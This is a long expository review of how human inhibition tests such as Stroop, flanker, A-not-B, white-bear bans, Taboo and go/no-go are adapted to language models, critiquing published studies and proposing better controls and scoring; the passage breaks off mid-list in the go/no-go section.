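Good scores are ambiguous too, because a model can pass without resisting the cued word in each sentence. According to *Hayling and stroop tests tap dissociable deficits and network-level neural correlates*, healthy people often find an unrelated word by naming objects they can see in the room. A model that has read the "banana" example could similarly work through a list of fruit. To check for this, the tester can present the same sentences in a different order. If the answers still come in the original order, the model is probably running through a list. The tester can also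 read the log-probability of "ship" when the model answers "table", a measure covered in a later section.

The tester can measure the strength of each habit by running the second section's sentences under the first section's instruction, and then select sentences that range from nearly certain endings to open ones. Llama 2's habits may have been weak and easy to override in Italian, which made up only 0.11 percent of its pretraining text. Translation can remove a habit altogether. For example, "London was a city very" is a poor prompt in English because the adjective would normally come before "city". Sentences that researchers often quote, like the one about the captain, are also risky, because a model may have been trained on them together with an explanation of the test.

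### Habits built within the prompt

A tester can build the habit in the prompt instead of relying on one learned in training. This approach is based on an experiment with infants. An adult repeatedly hides a toy under box A and lets the baby find it, then hides it under box B while the baby watches. Babies of about 8 to 12 months often still reach for box A, a mistake psychologists call the A-not-B error.

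Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, turned this into a multiple-choice test. They gave models 3, 5, 10 or 25 solved examples with two options each, then a new question. In the ordinary version, the examples followed the standard format. In the A-not-B version, the correct answer to every example was A and the correct answer to the new question was B. The questions covered arithmetic, common sense, cause and effect, and science. Each model answered 100 questions per subject in each version.

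The arithmetic results after 25 examples show how much the four models differed.

| Model | Accuracy after ordinary examples | Accuracy when every example's answer was A |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 36% | 6% |
| Llama3-70b | 28% | 24% |
| Qwen1.5-7b | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50% | 28% |

Han and colleagues report that Llama3-8b's accuracy dropped by 83.3 percent relative to its starting level, or 30 percentage points. On average, longer runs of A's reduced accuracy more, and the two smaller models lost more accuracy than the two larger ones. Accuracy on science questions hardly changed.

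These results show that a run of identical answers can pull a model towards repeating them, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, yet Llama3-70b scored only 28 percent on arithmetic after ordinary examples, so something was already pushing it towards wrong answers before the run of A's was introduced. Its score then fell by another 4 points, which could be due to chance with 100 questions.

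Qwen1.5-7b improved when every example's answer was A, so Han and colleagues suspected that it had a built-in preference for A or B and repeated the arithmetic test with other labels. When the examples' answer was always C and the correct final answer was D, accuracy dropped by 34 percent after 25 examples, and with E and F it dropped by 41 percent. The model did have a habit of repeating the examples' answer, but using A and B as labels had masked it. Other testers should therefore rotate the labels from the start.

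Han and colleagues also asked Llama3-8b to explain its answers, which helped, but its accuracy still fell from 48 percent with no examples to 18 percent with 25. In another test, they gave two Llama3 models 80 examples with five answer options. A, B, C and D were each correct 20 times, and E never was. The correct answer to the final question was E, and both models did worse than when all five letters had appeared equally often. This second test is a weaker test of inhibition because the examples don't build up a single response for the model to hold back. The result may only show that the models had learned to rule out E.

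The human comparison is too small to support firm conclusions. Four mathematics students took part, two in each version, and their results differed by at most 2 percent. They also solved every example themselves, whereas the models received the answers.

A more basic difficulty with the A-not-B test is that the prompt doesn't tell the model to ignore the pattern. Pretraining rewards continuing patterns, and 25 A's in a row are evidence that the next answer will be A, so a model that answers A may have treated the task as continuing the series. The tester can reduce this ambiguity by stating that the position of the correct answer is random and that each question must be solved on its own.

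Pattern Match Suppression, one of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, does instruct the model to break a pattern. It asks for a series of six symbols that alternates between A and B but ends unexpectedly. The prompt supplies A, B, A, B, A, and the correct last symbol is another A. All the models did badly, and among the larger ones only GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3 with further training ever got it right. As McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, "unexpectedly" is vague. "Make the last two symbols the same" would be clearer.

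To check for a habit built in the prompt, the tester first asks the final question without any examples, to see whether the model can answer it and whether it already favours a letter. The tester then restores the examples and replaces the final question with one that has no content, such as a choice between two options that both read "none". If the probability of A rises with the number of examples, the prompt has created a habit, and the size of the rise measures its strength. Mixing in a few examples with the answer B should weaken the habit.

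Memorised questions make this test too easy. The models scored above 90 percent on nearly all the science questions whatever the examples looked like, and Han and colleagues suspect that the questions were in the training data. Very hard questions don't work well either, because a model that can't answer them is likely to follow the pattern anyway. The most useful questions are new ones that the model usually answers correctly but without near-certainty. Their wording should closely match the examples, because a final question that looks different may signal that the pattern has ended.

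### Words made salient by being forbidden

People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Psychologists call this ironic rebound, and the classic experiment dates from 1987. A ban could backfire in a language model for a simpler reason. The instruction "do not mention sheep" puts the word "sheep" into the text the model is continuing, which could make the model more likely to write it.

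Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models for this effect with 5,000 prompts. Each prompt gave a topic, such as farm animals, banned a word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They measured the banned word's probability after the filler, without having the model write a reply. They report that bans made the word more likely, especially when the filler was about the same topic, and that repetitive filler produced the weakest rebound. One of the largest models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

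The comparison behind this finding is weak. Mann and colleagues mainly compared the word's probability at each length of filler with its average probability after the longest fillers, where they assume the ban has worn off. But a word may become less likely as its last mention gets further away, whether or not it was banned. They also compared the prompts with versions that left out the ban, but those versions left out the word too. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, had not been trained to follow instructions, so there was little reason to expect them to obey a ban.

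The missing condition is a prompt that mentions the word in passing. Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 0.10 when the prompt does not contain it, 0.30 when the prompt mentions sheep in an unrelated remark, and 0.15 when the prompt forbids it. The ban has backfired compared with no mention, but it has halved the word's probability compared with the passing mention. The rise from 0.10 to 0.15 comes from the word's presence in the prompt.

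*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) came closer to this design. It used 17 concepts and gave each model five versions of every prompt. For "Describe an arctic environment", one version added nothing, one asked for a white bear, one forbade it by name, one forbade it by description, and one forbade something unrelated. Llama-3.1-8B's written replies mentioned the concept 10 percent of the time when the prompt added nothing, 12.3 percent when it forbade something unrelated, and never when it forbade the concept by name or by description.

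The count of mentions under the ban was zero, but this may overstate how well the ban worked. The stated method excludes replies under the ban that mentioned the forbidden concept, and if the count left out those replies too, it had to be zero. The test was also easy, because the model usually left the concept out even without a ban.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained simple classifiers to detect the concept in the model's internal activity. The concept was easier to detect when the prompt banned it than when the prompt did not refer to it, and easiest when the prompt asked for it. Full ironic rebound would require the signal to be strongest under the ban. A model may also need to keep track of a forbidden word to avoid it, so detecting the word in the model's internal activity does not by itself show a failure.

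In Rana's measurements, banning a word raised its probability at the moment of answering on about 16 percent of the 2,500 prompts, though on most of those the model's most likely answer still obeyed the ban. The probability rose about twice as often among failures (27 percent) as among successes (13 percent). In another 40 percent of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining failures, it made little difference. These results suggest that most of this model's failures came from a ban that was too weak rather than one that raised the word's probability.

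An earlier version of Rana's paper also tried to identify backfiring from the model's attention, meaning how heavily it drew on different parts of the prompt. In 90 percent of failures, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". The corrected version reports that the same was true of 93 percent of successes, so the pattern doesn't explain the failures. Studies that look for the cause of errors in a model's internal activity should also check whether correct answers show the same pattern.

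Rana's prompts have a weakness as inhibition items. If a model must name the capital of France in one word but may not say "Paris", it has no good answer. A model that says "Paris" may be putting accuracy ahead of the ban rather than failing to hold the word back.

The party game Taboo avoids this problem because players can describe a word in many ways without using the forbidden ones. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 194 Italian Taboo cards. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, between 66 and 75 percent of the descriptions broke the rules, which clearly demonstrates a prepotent response. When the prompt listed them, Gemma 3 4B complied on 91.2 percent of the cards, while gpt-oss-20b complied on 97.4 percent with reasoning and 72.2 percent without it.

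Some of the remaining errors did not involve the forbidden words, because Candussio and colleagues also counted a description as a failure if it contained the target word, even though the prompt never explicitly ruled that out. A tester should report such cases separately. A tester should also check that the descriptions are still useful, since a model can avoid every forbidden word by writing something vague. Candussio and colleagues did this by asking both models and people to guess the target from the description.

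The simplest way to vary the strength of this kind of habit is to change the topic of the prompt. "Describe a farm" makes "sheep" more likely than "describe a harbour" does. The tester can also forbid the word by describing it instead of naming it. Rana expects this to help when naming the word makes it more likely, but did not test it. Longer filler between the ban and the answer may weaken the instruction, but a version that mentions the word only in passing needs the same filler for comparison.

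White bears are a poor choice of forbidden word, because models have probably read about the original experiment and may recognise the test. Unnatural wording can also make the instruction ambiguous. Mann and colleagues put all their prompts in lower case and removed the punctuation. In a line such as "do not mention sheep cows and pigs are often raised for food", it is unclear where the ban ends, and a model might reasonably take it to cover cows and pigs too.

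## Stroop and flanker tests

A Stroop test relies on a habit of reading words rather than naming their ink colors. Models probably already have this habit, since their training gives them far more practice at reading. A tester can check for it by showing the model the word RED in blue ink and asking for a one-word answer, without saying whether to report the word or the color.

### Setting up the trials

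The closest copy of Stroop's own task uses images of coloured words, so it requires a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. The colours should be few and easy to tell apart. If a model mistakes orange ink for red and the printed word is RED, it will appear to have read the word instead of naming the ink colour. Asking the model to name plain coloured squares first shows which colours it confuses.

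Crossing four words with four inks gives 16 combinations, 4 congruent and 12 incongruent. Repeating the congruent ones to even out the numbers makes the word predict the ink. *Working Memory Capacity Depends on Attention Control, but Not Selective Attention*, a study of people, used four colours in blocks of 48 trials and made 25, 50 or 75 percent of each block congruent. At 25 percent, the word gives no information about the ink. At 75 percent, someone who only read the words would be right three times out of four. A model can learn these odds only if it gets many items in the same conversation.

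Neutral items come in several kinds. *Dissociating task, semantic, and response conflict in cognitive aging* gave people five types of stimulus in coloured ink:

- rows of shapes
- words unrelated to colour, such as AREA
- words that bring a different colour to mind, such as GRASS in blue
- colour words that were never a correct answer, such as PINK
- colour words that were possible answers, such as RED

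Each step adds one more source of conflict, so the step at which a model starts to fail gives some evidence about the cause. However, a tester should not copy that study's pairings of items and ink colors, because each item appeared in only one color. RED was always printed in blue, so a model that saw many such trials in one conversation could learn to answer "blue" to RED without using the ink color.

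The tester also has to choose between single items and lists. Lists have long been used with people. *The Impact of Cladribine Tablets on Cognition Over One Year* describes a clinical version in which patients get 100 items in five columns and 45 seconds per page. The first page has colour words in black, the second has coloured Xs, and the third has colour words in conflicting inks. A model gets the list as one image and gives one long reply, which makes scoring harder. Errors in the reply depend on each other, because a model that switches to reading at the sixth word gets every later word wrong, so ten lists of 40 words are closer to ten observations than to 400. Also, if the model skips the third word, a program that compares answers by position will mark most of the later ones wrong, even if the model named every other ink correctly. Asking for numbered answers makes skipped words easier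 to spot.

Free-form replies need their own scoring categories. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models*, which tested six open models including InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, distinguished replies that gave only the ink color from replies that gave both the ink color and the word. "The word red in blue" contains the right answer, blue, but doesn't show that the model chose it over red, so it is best to count such replies separately or require a one-word answer. The test set had 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images, so a single wrong reply to a congruent image lowers the congruent score by 10 percentage points.

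Scoring should also separate wrong answers by type. Suppose a model answers 100 incongruent items in four colours. It names the ink 70 times, gives the printed word 24 times and gives one of the two remaining colours 6 times. Random errors would produce the printed word about as often as each of the other two colours, or about 3 times. The other 21 printed-word answers suggest a habit of reading. In general, with k colours, the excess of printed-word answers over the number expected from random errors is w − o/(k − 2), where w is the number of answers that repeat the printed word and o is the number that name another wrong colour in the set.

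### Why congruent trials are a poor baseline

On congruent trials, such as RED in red ink, reading the word and naming the ink give the same answer, so a correct reply doesn't show which one the model did. With four colours, a model that always reads the word scores 100 percent on congruent trials and 0 percent on incongruent ones. A model that guesses at random scores 25 percent on both and shows no interference, so the interference effect alone can't distinguish it from a model with perfect control.

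Coloured Xs help to separate these cases, as five invented models show.

| Invented model | Congruent words | Incongruent words | Coloured Xs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the ink | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always reads a colour word if there is one, otherwise names the ink | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Can identify every ink but reads the colour word on 40% of trials | 100% | 60% | 100% |
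| Can identify the ink on 60% of trials and otherwise reads the word, or guesses if there is none | 100% | 60% | 70% |

The last two models get identical scores on coloured words, so the usual measure of interference is 40 points for both. One identifies the ink colours well and loses 40 points because it reads the word instead. The other has trouble identifying the ink and falls back on the word, and it loses only 10 points compared with its own score on the Xs. A tester should report all three accuracies, since a difference between two of them can hide either problem.

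### Long lists of coloured words

The most widely reported Stroop test of language models is *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* by Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan, published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026. Its main experiments used two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dolan writes that each image held 1 to 40 words, and the model had to either read the words or name their colours. The five conditions were matching colour words, conflicting colour words, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings of Xs. heise's *Stroop effect* adds that each string had as many Xs as the corresponding colour word had letters.

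Both models read the words almost perfectly. They named most ink colours correctly on short lists of conflicting words, but not on long ones. The PNAS Nexus press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, gives GPT-4o's accuracy for lists of 5, 10 and 40 conflicting words, and TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* adds the figure for 20. The last column shows each accuracy multiplied by the length of the list.

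| Conflicting words in the list | GPT-4o's accuracy | Average number of inks named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 |
| 20 | 22% | 4.4 |
| 40 | 15% | 6.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 percent at 20 words and 24 percent at 40 words. According to TechRadar's account of the paper, people stay at around 95 percent even in tests that last up to an hour.

Dolan gives lower figures for the conflicting lists, with GPT-4o at 1 percent for both 20 and 40 words and Claude at 10 percent for 40. These figures probably belong to the mixed lists. PNAS Nexus puts accuracy on the conflicting words in mixed lists near 0 percent, and heise gives 0 percent for mixed lists of 40. The higher figures also appear in the press release and in TechRadar, which quotes the paper at length.

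GPT-4o named about five inks correctly however long the list was. It may have named the ink for the first few words and read the rest, or it may have got a few long lists entirely right and read the others from the start. Averages fit both explanations, but plotting accuracy by position would distinguish them. If GPT-4o switches partway through, it should do as well on the first five words of a 40-word list as on a five-word list. Claude named about 15 inks correctly in a list of 20 but fewer than 10 in a list of 40, which doesn't fit a switch after a fixed number of words. The extra words seem to have hurt its answers to words it could otherwise handle.

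The meaning of the failure depends heavily on whether the models were reading the words or guessing. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Supplementary Materials*, an early posting of the work, described accuracy as falling "toward chance levels", which suggests guessing. The published abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes a "near-total performance collapse". The figures fit the later wording better. Guessing among k colours gives an accuracy of 1/k, so 15 percent is below chance for any set of up to six colours, and a score near zero is below chance for any reasonable set. A model that far below chance must be systematically using the wrong feature, and Dolan reports that the models went back to reading the words.

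The mixed lists were even harder, although they contained fewer conflicts. One possible reason is that the correct answer to a matching word is the same as the printed word. By the time a conflicting word comes up, the model's reply may already contain a run of answers that look like reading, much like the runs of A's in the tests by Han and colleagues. A tester could check this by presenting the same words in two orders, with the matching words first or last. If the model's own answers build a habit of reading the printed word, it should make more errors on the conflicting words when the matching words come first.

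The models named the colours of Xs almost perfectly, so they could see the colours, keep their place in a list and write 40 answers. heise also mentions a drop in accuracy on matching lists of 40 words, although the abstract calls accuracy there "excellent". Reading the words instead of naming their colours can't have caused that drop, because both give the same answers on a matching list. Skipping or repeating words could have, so the models may also have lost their place among the words on conflicting lists, which would explain a small part of the decline there.

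The office words are more informative because, like the meaningless word BLICK, they show whether a model is reading the word instead of naming its colour. A model that did this would answer "desk" to DESK in green. According to the passage of the paper quoted by TechRadar, the models did worse on conflicting words than in the neutral conditions. heise reports that they were completely correct only on the Xs. Office words therefore seem to have caused some errors, though fewer than conflicting colour words did. If the models mostly made those errors by answering with the written word, they had partly stopped doing the colour task, and competition between two colours explains only some of the collapse.

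PNAS Nexus also describes a conversation from January 10, 2025, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten conflicting words with no instructions. It identified the Stroop task, listed each word with its colour, and got 7 of the 10 right. The press release presents this as a gap between recognising the task and carrying it out, but it is a single conversation, and the score was close to the 76 percent Claude got on lists of 20 with instructions. The exchange is better evidence that models have read about the Stroop task, which makes it harder to treat their behaviour on it as naive.

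In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran smaller checks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes the paper as finding only "slight" improvements. GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode could name the colours without errors by writing and running code, but Patel doesn't count this as a pass. The checks included no models released in 2026, so they are poor evidence about the models in use by the end of that year.

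### Single items and "squared" tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, tested far more models on shorter trials and reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave 108 vision-language models Stroop and flanker images one at a time, each with two possible answers. The open models had between 1 and 110 billion parameters, and the proprietary ones included GPT-4o.

The Stroop set used seven colours, with 42 congruent and 42 incongruent trials. Two flanker sets, one with letters and one with digits, each had 90 trials of each kind. Accuracy was reliably higher on congruent trials in all three sets, and models that did well with letters also tended to do well with digits.

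Models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters, which made up most of the sample, were nearly perfect on congruent trials. On incongruent trials they scored below the 50 percent expected by chance with two options, so they chose the distractor more often than the correct answer. The largest models, at around 100 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on both. Luo and colleagues compare this to people, who resolve conflict better when they have more time to process the stimulus, and suggest that control can emerge from scaling up general-purpose learning. The comparison is loose because the large and small models also differ in how developers trained them. The result shows that some vision-language models can reliably name the ink color of a single conflicting word.

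Luo and colleagues also ran 238 control trials that separately tested colour naming, word reading and locating items. Average accuracy on these was 85 percent, although they describe the models as at or near ceiling. Some of the weaker models may therefore have answered with the word because they couldn't identify the ink colour, like the last invented model in the table of baselines. Flanker versions with arrows or symbols gave much the same results as those with letters and digits, so the interference doesn't depend on using letters.

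The standard tasks can be too easy to be useful for testing large models, so the study added harder "squared" versions, a design that Burgoyne and colleagues introduced for people in 2023. In the squared Stroop task, the two answer options are also coloured words, and the model must choose the option whose word names the target's ink colour. If the target is RED in blue ink, and the options are RED in blue and BLUE in red, the correct choice is BLUE in red. Word and ink colour can conflict in the target, the options, both or neither.

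The four conditions help to show what a model is doing when it fails. The table lists the results that four ways of matching would produce if both options use the same two colours.

| What the model matches | No conflict | Conflict in the options only | Conflict in the target only | Conflict in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's ink to option's word, as instructed | Right | Right | Right | Right |
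| Target's word to option's word | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Target's ink to option's ink | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Target's word to option's ink | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A model that confuses word and ink twice gets every trial in the bottom row right, even though that condition looks like the hardest. A good score there therefore means little unless the model also does well when only one part conflicts.

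In the squared Stroop task, the models did better when only the options conflicted than when only the target did, which is what matching word to word would produce. In the squared flanker tasks, the model had to choose the option whose middle character matched the characters surrounding the target's middle one. There, models did better when only the target conflicted than when only the options did. With letters, they scored about the same when both parts conflicted as when only the options did. Matching surroundings to surroundings would produce both flanker results. For example, if the target is HHSHH and the options are SSHSS and HHSHH, the correct choice is SSHSS because its middle letter is H, but a model matching surroundings would choose HHSHH, which is identical to the target.

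Many of the errors may therefore come from choosing the option that most resembles the target. That is a failure to follow the instruction and arguably a prepotent response, but it differs from the habit of reading words that the Stroop task is known for. GPT-4o handled the standard tasks well but had trouble with the squared ones.

### Is the failure due to the transformer?

In their abstract, Patel and colleagues conclude from the long lists that transformer attention is "fundamentally limited in their capacity for conflict resolution across extended contexts". A transformer is the design behind most current language models, and attention is how it draws on different parts of its input. Luo and colleagues tested single items, so their results don't directly contradict this claim about long lists. But the results do make it unlikely that transformers are generally unable to give the ink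 priority over the word.

The results on long lists don't establish a limit of the architecture either. GPT-4o had dropped to 57 percent at 10 words, while Claude still scored 76 percent at 20. Both are transformers, so the large difference in where they fail must come from something else, such as their training or the way they process images. To attribute the remaining failure to the architecture, researchers would need to compare transformers with a different architecture trained on the same data, or show that no amount of suitable training removes it.

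Patel concedes much of this in the interview with Dolan, saying, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task." Patel expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists, but regards this as a specific skill learned through exposure rather than general control. Researchers could test this by training a model on long Stroop lists until it succeeds, then giving it long lists with a different conflict, such as naming the middle letter in rows of flankers. If the improvement didn't carry over, that would support Patel's view. People would need the same test, since practice improved their Stroop performance too, and that improvement may not carry over to flankers.

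Research on the n-back memory task shows that explanations tracing a psychological limit to the transformer can be wrong. Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that attention might be responsible for models' poor scores on the task. Gong later traced such errors to interference from other letters. On most of the matches that models missed, the relevant attention components focused on the correct letter. In tiny transformers that Gong trained from scratch, imprecise attention limited those with a single attention layer, but adding a second layer removed that limit. A similar study of Stroop lists could check whether a model still has the ink colour available internally when it answers with the word.

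A tester who can see only the model's replies can run a simpler experiment, presenting the same 40 words in three ways: as one image, as 40 images in one conversation, and as 40 images in separate conversations. If accuracy falls only with the single image, the problem may lie in how the model processes a crowded picture. If it also falls over the 40 images in one conversation, the growing context is a better explanation. A further condition that repeats "name the ink" with every image would make the comparison with people fairer, because the human study with blocks of 48 trials kept brief instructions at the bottom of the screen throughout.

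### What a text-only Stroop task leaves out

In a text-only version, the prompt might say, "The word RED is printed in blue ink. What colour is the ink?" This suits models that can't take images and avoids any problem with seeing colours. It also removes most of the original task's difficulty, because the prompt already names the ink colour and the model only has to pick one of two colour words and repeat it. *CogBattery* notes that its own text versions also leave out the time pressure and the physical response.

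The usual neutral items don't work well here either. If the prompt says "The word XXXX is printed in blue ink", "blue" is the only colour word, so a model that copies any colour word it finds will answer correctly. A better control contains two colour words, neither of which is the printed word, for example "The word TABLE, in a red frame, is printed in blue ink." If the model also answers "red" here, it is mixing up the two descriptions, and the error has little to do with a habit of reading.

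The tester should also ask "What is the word?" about the same items. If a model makes as many mistakes reporting the word as reporting the ink, it doesn't show the asymmetry that led Stroop to attribute the interference to the habit of reading. Putting the ink before the word in half of the prompts would show whether the model just tends to answer with the first or last colour in the prompt.

Giving the ink as a colour code brings back some of the difficulty. Web pages use #0000FF for blue, so a model given the word RED with that code has to translate the code into a name, while the wrong answer is already in the prompt. Models that don't know the code will fail even without a conflicting word, so the test needs a control that pairs the same codes with Xs instead of colour words.

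*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* replaces ink colour with a conflict between a word's usual meaning and a new one, which gives a text model a real habit to overcome. It tested 11 small open models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, OLMo and Mistral families, including base and instruction-trained versions. All of them showed interference. The smallest effect came from redefining a word as its opposite, which the paper considers the closest equivalent of a Stroop conflict. This effect averaged 1.16 on a log scale, so the old meaning cut the odds of the instructed answer over the habitual one to about a third. The three other kinds of conflict had effects two to four times as large on that scale. This is a better test of a trained habit than two colour words in a sentence, although it doesn't measure how models handle colours and printed words in images.

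### Flanker tests in text

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave models a flanker task made of ordinary letters. The instruction was to say "YES" if the middle letter was C and "NO" if it was B, followed by a row such as C C C B C C C. They tested six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families: Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion). They used 30 versions of the prompts.

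The models scored below published results for people on the flanker task, although they beat people on most tests of working memory. All six could repeat 50 digits with 99 or 100 percent accuracy, whereas people typically manage about seven. Their flanker errors are therefore unlikely to come from failing to retain a row of seven letters. De Langis and colleagues conclude that models have a weakness in control that a large memory doesn't make up for.

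Alternatively, the models may have had trouble finding the middle letter. A person sees it at a glance, but a model processes the row as a sequence of tokens and has to work out which position is fourth of seven. The memory tests lend this some support, because the same models' accuracy at repeating 15 digits backwards, which also depends on position, ranged from 0 percent for the smaller Qwen2 to 83 percent for the larger Llama. Seven letters should be easier, but a tester can check by using flankers with no assigned answer, as in X X X B X X X. The tester should also ask for the fourth letter in some prompts and the middle letter in others.

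A row of identical flankers also lets a model succeed without finding the middle. In C C C B C C C, the answer is the letter that appears only once, and in C C C C C C C there is only one letter to choose, so a model that picks the odd one out whenever there is one scores 100 percent on both. Placing a second B elsewhere in the row defeats this strategy. The original human task assigned two letters to each response, which allows another useful variation. H and K shared a response, so an H between two K's has different letters around it but no conflict over the answer, while an H between two S's also has a conflict. Comparing the two shows whether different letters alone are enough to cause errors.

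A row of text also lacks the physical distance between letters that affects people's scores. Adding spaces mainly changes how the tokenizer splits the prompt. The tester can instead vary the number of flankers, as Luo and colleagues did in their image controls.

de Langis and colleagues also tested two small models that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning improved flanker performance. It did not help on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, where models had to work out a sorting rule from feedback on 102 cards and adjust when the rule changed without warning. The reasoning models also often wrote very long passages about simple problems.

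The improvement on the flanker task could mean that written reasoning helps the model follow the instruction despite the surrounding letters, or that the model numbers the letters and reads off the fourth one. Comparing the improvement on X X X B X X X with that on C C C B C C C can distinguish these explanations. If reasoning raises accuracy equally on both, it is helping the model find the middle letter. If it helps mainly when the flankers are C's, it is helping the model deal with the conflict.

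## Go/no-go tests

A language model cannot do nothing on a no-go trial, because it answers every prompt with at least one token, even if that token only ends its turn. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) met this problem while building a dataset that teaches models when to speak in group conversations. They point out that a model "must emit an output" at every turn, even when it should stay silent, so they had it print one punctuation mark for speaking and another for silence. *DiscussLLM* (2025) had used a special silent token for the same purpose. Similarly, go/no-go tests of language models usually treat "withhold" as a second label for the model to output.

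### Ways to represent a withheld response

In *CogBattery*, models replied PRESS or WITHHOLD. Because a model prints a word on every trial, it withholds only the word PRESS on a no-go trial, which is closer to interference control than to response inhibition. The format still works for testing whether a model follows a rule that conflicts with a habit. Replies are easy to score, and the tester can compare the probabilities of the two labels.

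A tester can ask the model to reply "press" to every letter except X, and to give an empty reply to X. The model still has to choose the end-of-turn token over "press", but an empty reply is the closest a written response can come to doing nothing. Chat models rarely have a reason to reply with nothing, and some may write "(no response)", so the tester should decide beforehand how to score such replies.

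Empty replies also have other causes. In *VisionTrap* (2025), a test with unanswerable questions about images, GPT-4o produced no output for 39 questions. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says that Claude sometimes returns an empty reply because it is following a pattern in the earlier messages. A reasoning model might also reach its length limit before it writes any visible text. Anthropic's service reports why each reply ended, so a tester can distinguish a natural ending from a refusal or a cut-off. Empty replies on go trials indicate roughly how often the model returns nothing for reasons unrelated to the X.

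In a running list, the model responds to a series of letters in one reply. It might write only the numbers of the letters that call for a press, so that "1, 2, 4, 5" means it withheld a press for the third letter. The earlier presses are in the model's own reply, where they can build a habit of pressing. But a missing number can also mean that the model lost track of its position in the list. *Centaur* (2024), a model of human cognition, used a sentence for each trial instead. Its text version of go/no-go data from 463 people contains lines such as "You see colour2 and press nothing", where "nothing" replaces the name of the button, so a withheld press leaves no gap.

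The last option is to give the model a tool, a function that the surrounding software runs when the model calls it. The tester defines a tool named "press" and tells the model to call it for every letter except X. On a no-go trial, the model may still write some text, but if it doesn't call the tool, the software records no press. Not calling the tool is the best match for response inhibition because the go response is an action with an effect outside the reply.

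A model that makes no tool call has not necessarily withheld one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models reasoned about whether they needed a tool before they acted. Two Llama models wrote that they intended to call the tool but never produced a call that the software could run, and the smaller model's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent. A tester who counted only calls could have mistaken this for restraint. The log should also include attempted calls. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) describes twelve replies that each requested two checks at once. The software rejected them all, so no checks appeared among the completed actions.

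### The proportion of go trials

Human studies usually use go trials 70 to 80 percent of the time to build a habit of pressing, but some use them more often. The protocol in PhenX Toolkit's *Response Inhibition (Go/NoGo Task)* has two runs of 500 letters, shown one per second, and each run has 450 go trials and 50 no-go trials.

The habit of pressing is weaker when go and no-go trials are equally common. Wessel (2018), in *Prepotent motor activity and inhibitory control demands*, found that about 40 percent of human studies used a 50:50 split and about 20 percent left more than four seconds between stimuli. Wessel then recorded people's brain activity during four versions of the task. They reliably showed signs of starting to prepare a press they then withheld only when the pace was fast and no-go trials were rare. Brain activity related to inhibition was 75 percent lower in the slow 50:50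 version than in the fast version with rare no-go trials.

Making no-go trials rarer leaves fewer chances to make the error, so it can reduce the number of errors even when the false alarm rate is higher. In 1,000 trials, a 45 percent false alarm rate on 63 no-go trials gives about 28 errors, while a 35 percent rate on 180 no-go trials gives 63. In people, a ratio of about three go trials to each no-go trial produces many false alarms under a wide range of conditions.

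A language model does not prepare a movement or respond under time pressure, so the proportion of go trials matters only if earlier trials are in its context window.

### Testing the effect of a run of go trials

Earlier items visible in the prompt can have a very large effect on a model's response. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight short descriptions labelled "cat" or "dog" and then a new description of a dog. Qwen3-8B favoured the correct label 86 percent of the time when the examples were balanced, 42 percent when seven of the eight were labelled "cat", and never when all eight were.

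The missing label may explain the last drop, from 42 percent to zero, better than the longer run does. When Liu labelled the examples with a mixture of five nonsense words, four models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". Models seem to treat the labels they have seen as the only possible answers. A go/no-go history should therefore include at least one no-go trial, or the model may fail to withhold only because it has never seen WITHHOLD used.

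Liu's main results come from base models, which are not trained as assistants. A go/no-go prompt would also normally state the rule and name both labels. In one instruction-trained Llama model, putting the examples in a chat format reduced the accuracy loss to 18 percentage points. Still, *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that models acting over many turns imitate their own earlier responses, and do so more when the history is longer.

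To test whether a run of go trials raises commission errors, the tester can write several histories of 20 trials, fill in the correct response to each, and then present one new letter:

- 10 go and 10 no-go trials in mixed order
- 16 go and 4 no-go trials in mixed order
- the same 4 no-go trials first, followed by 16 go trials in a row
- 4 go and 16 no-go trials in mixed order

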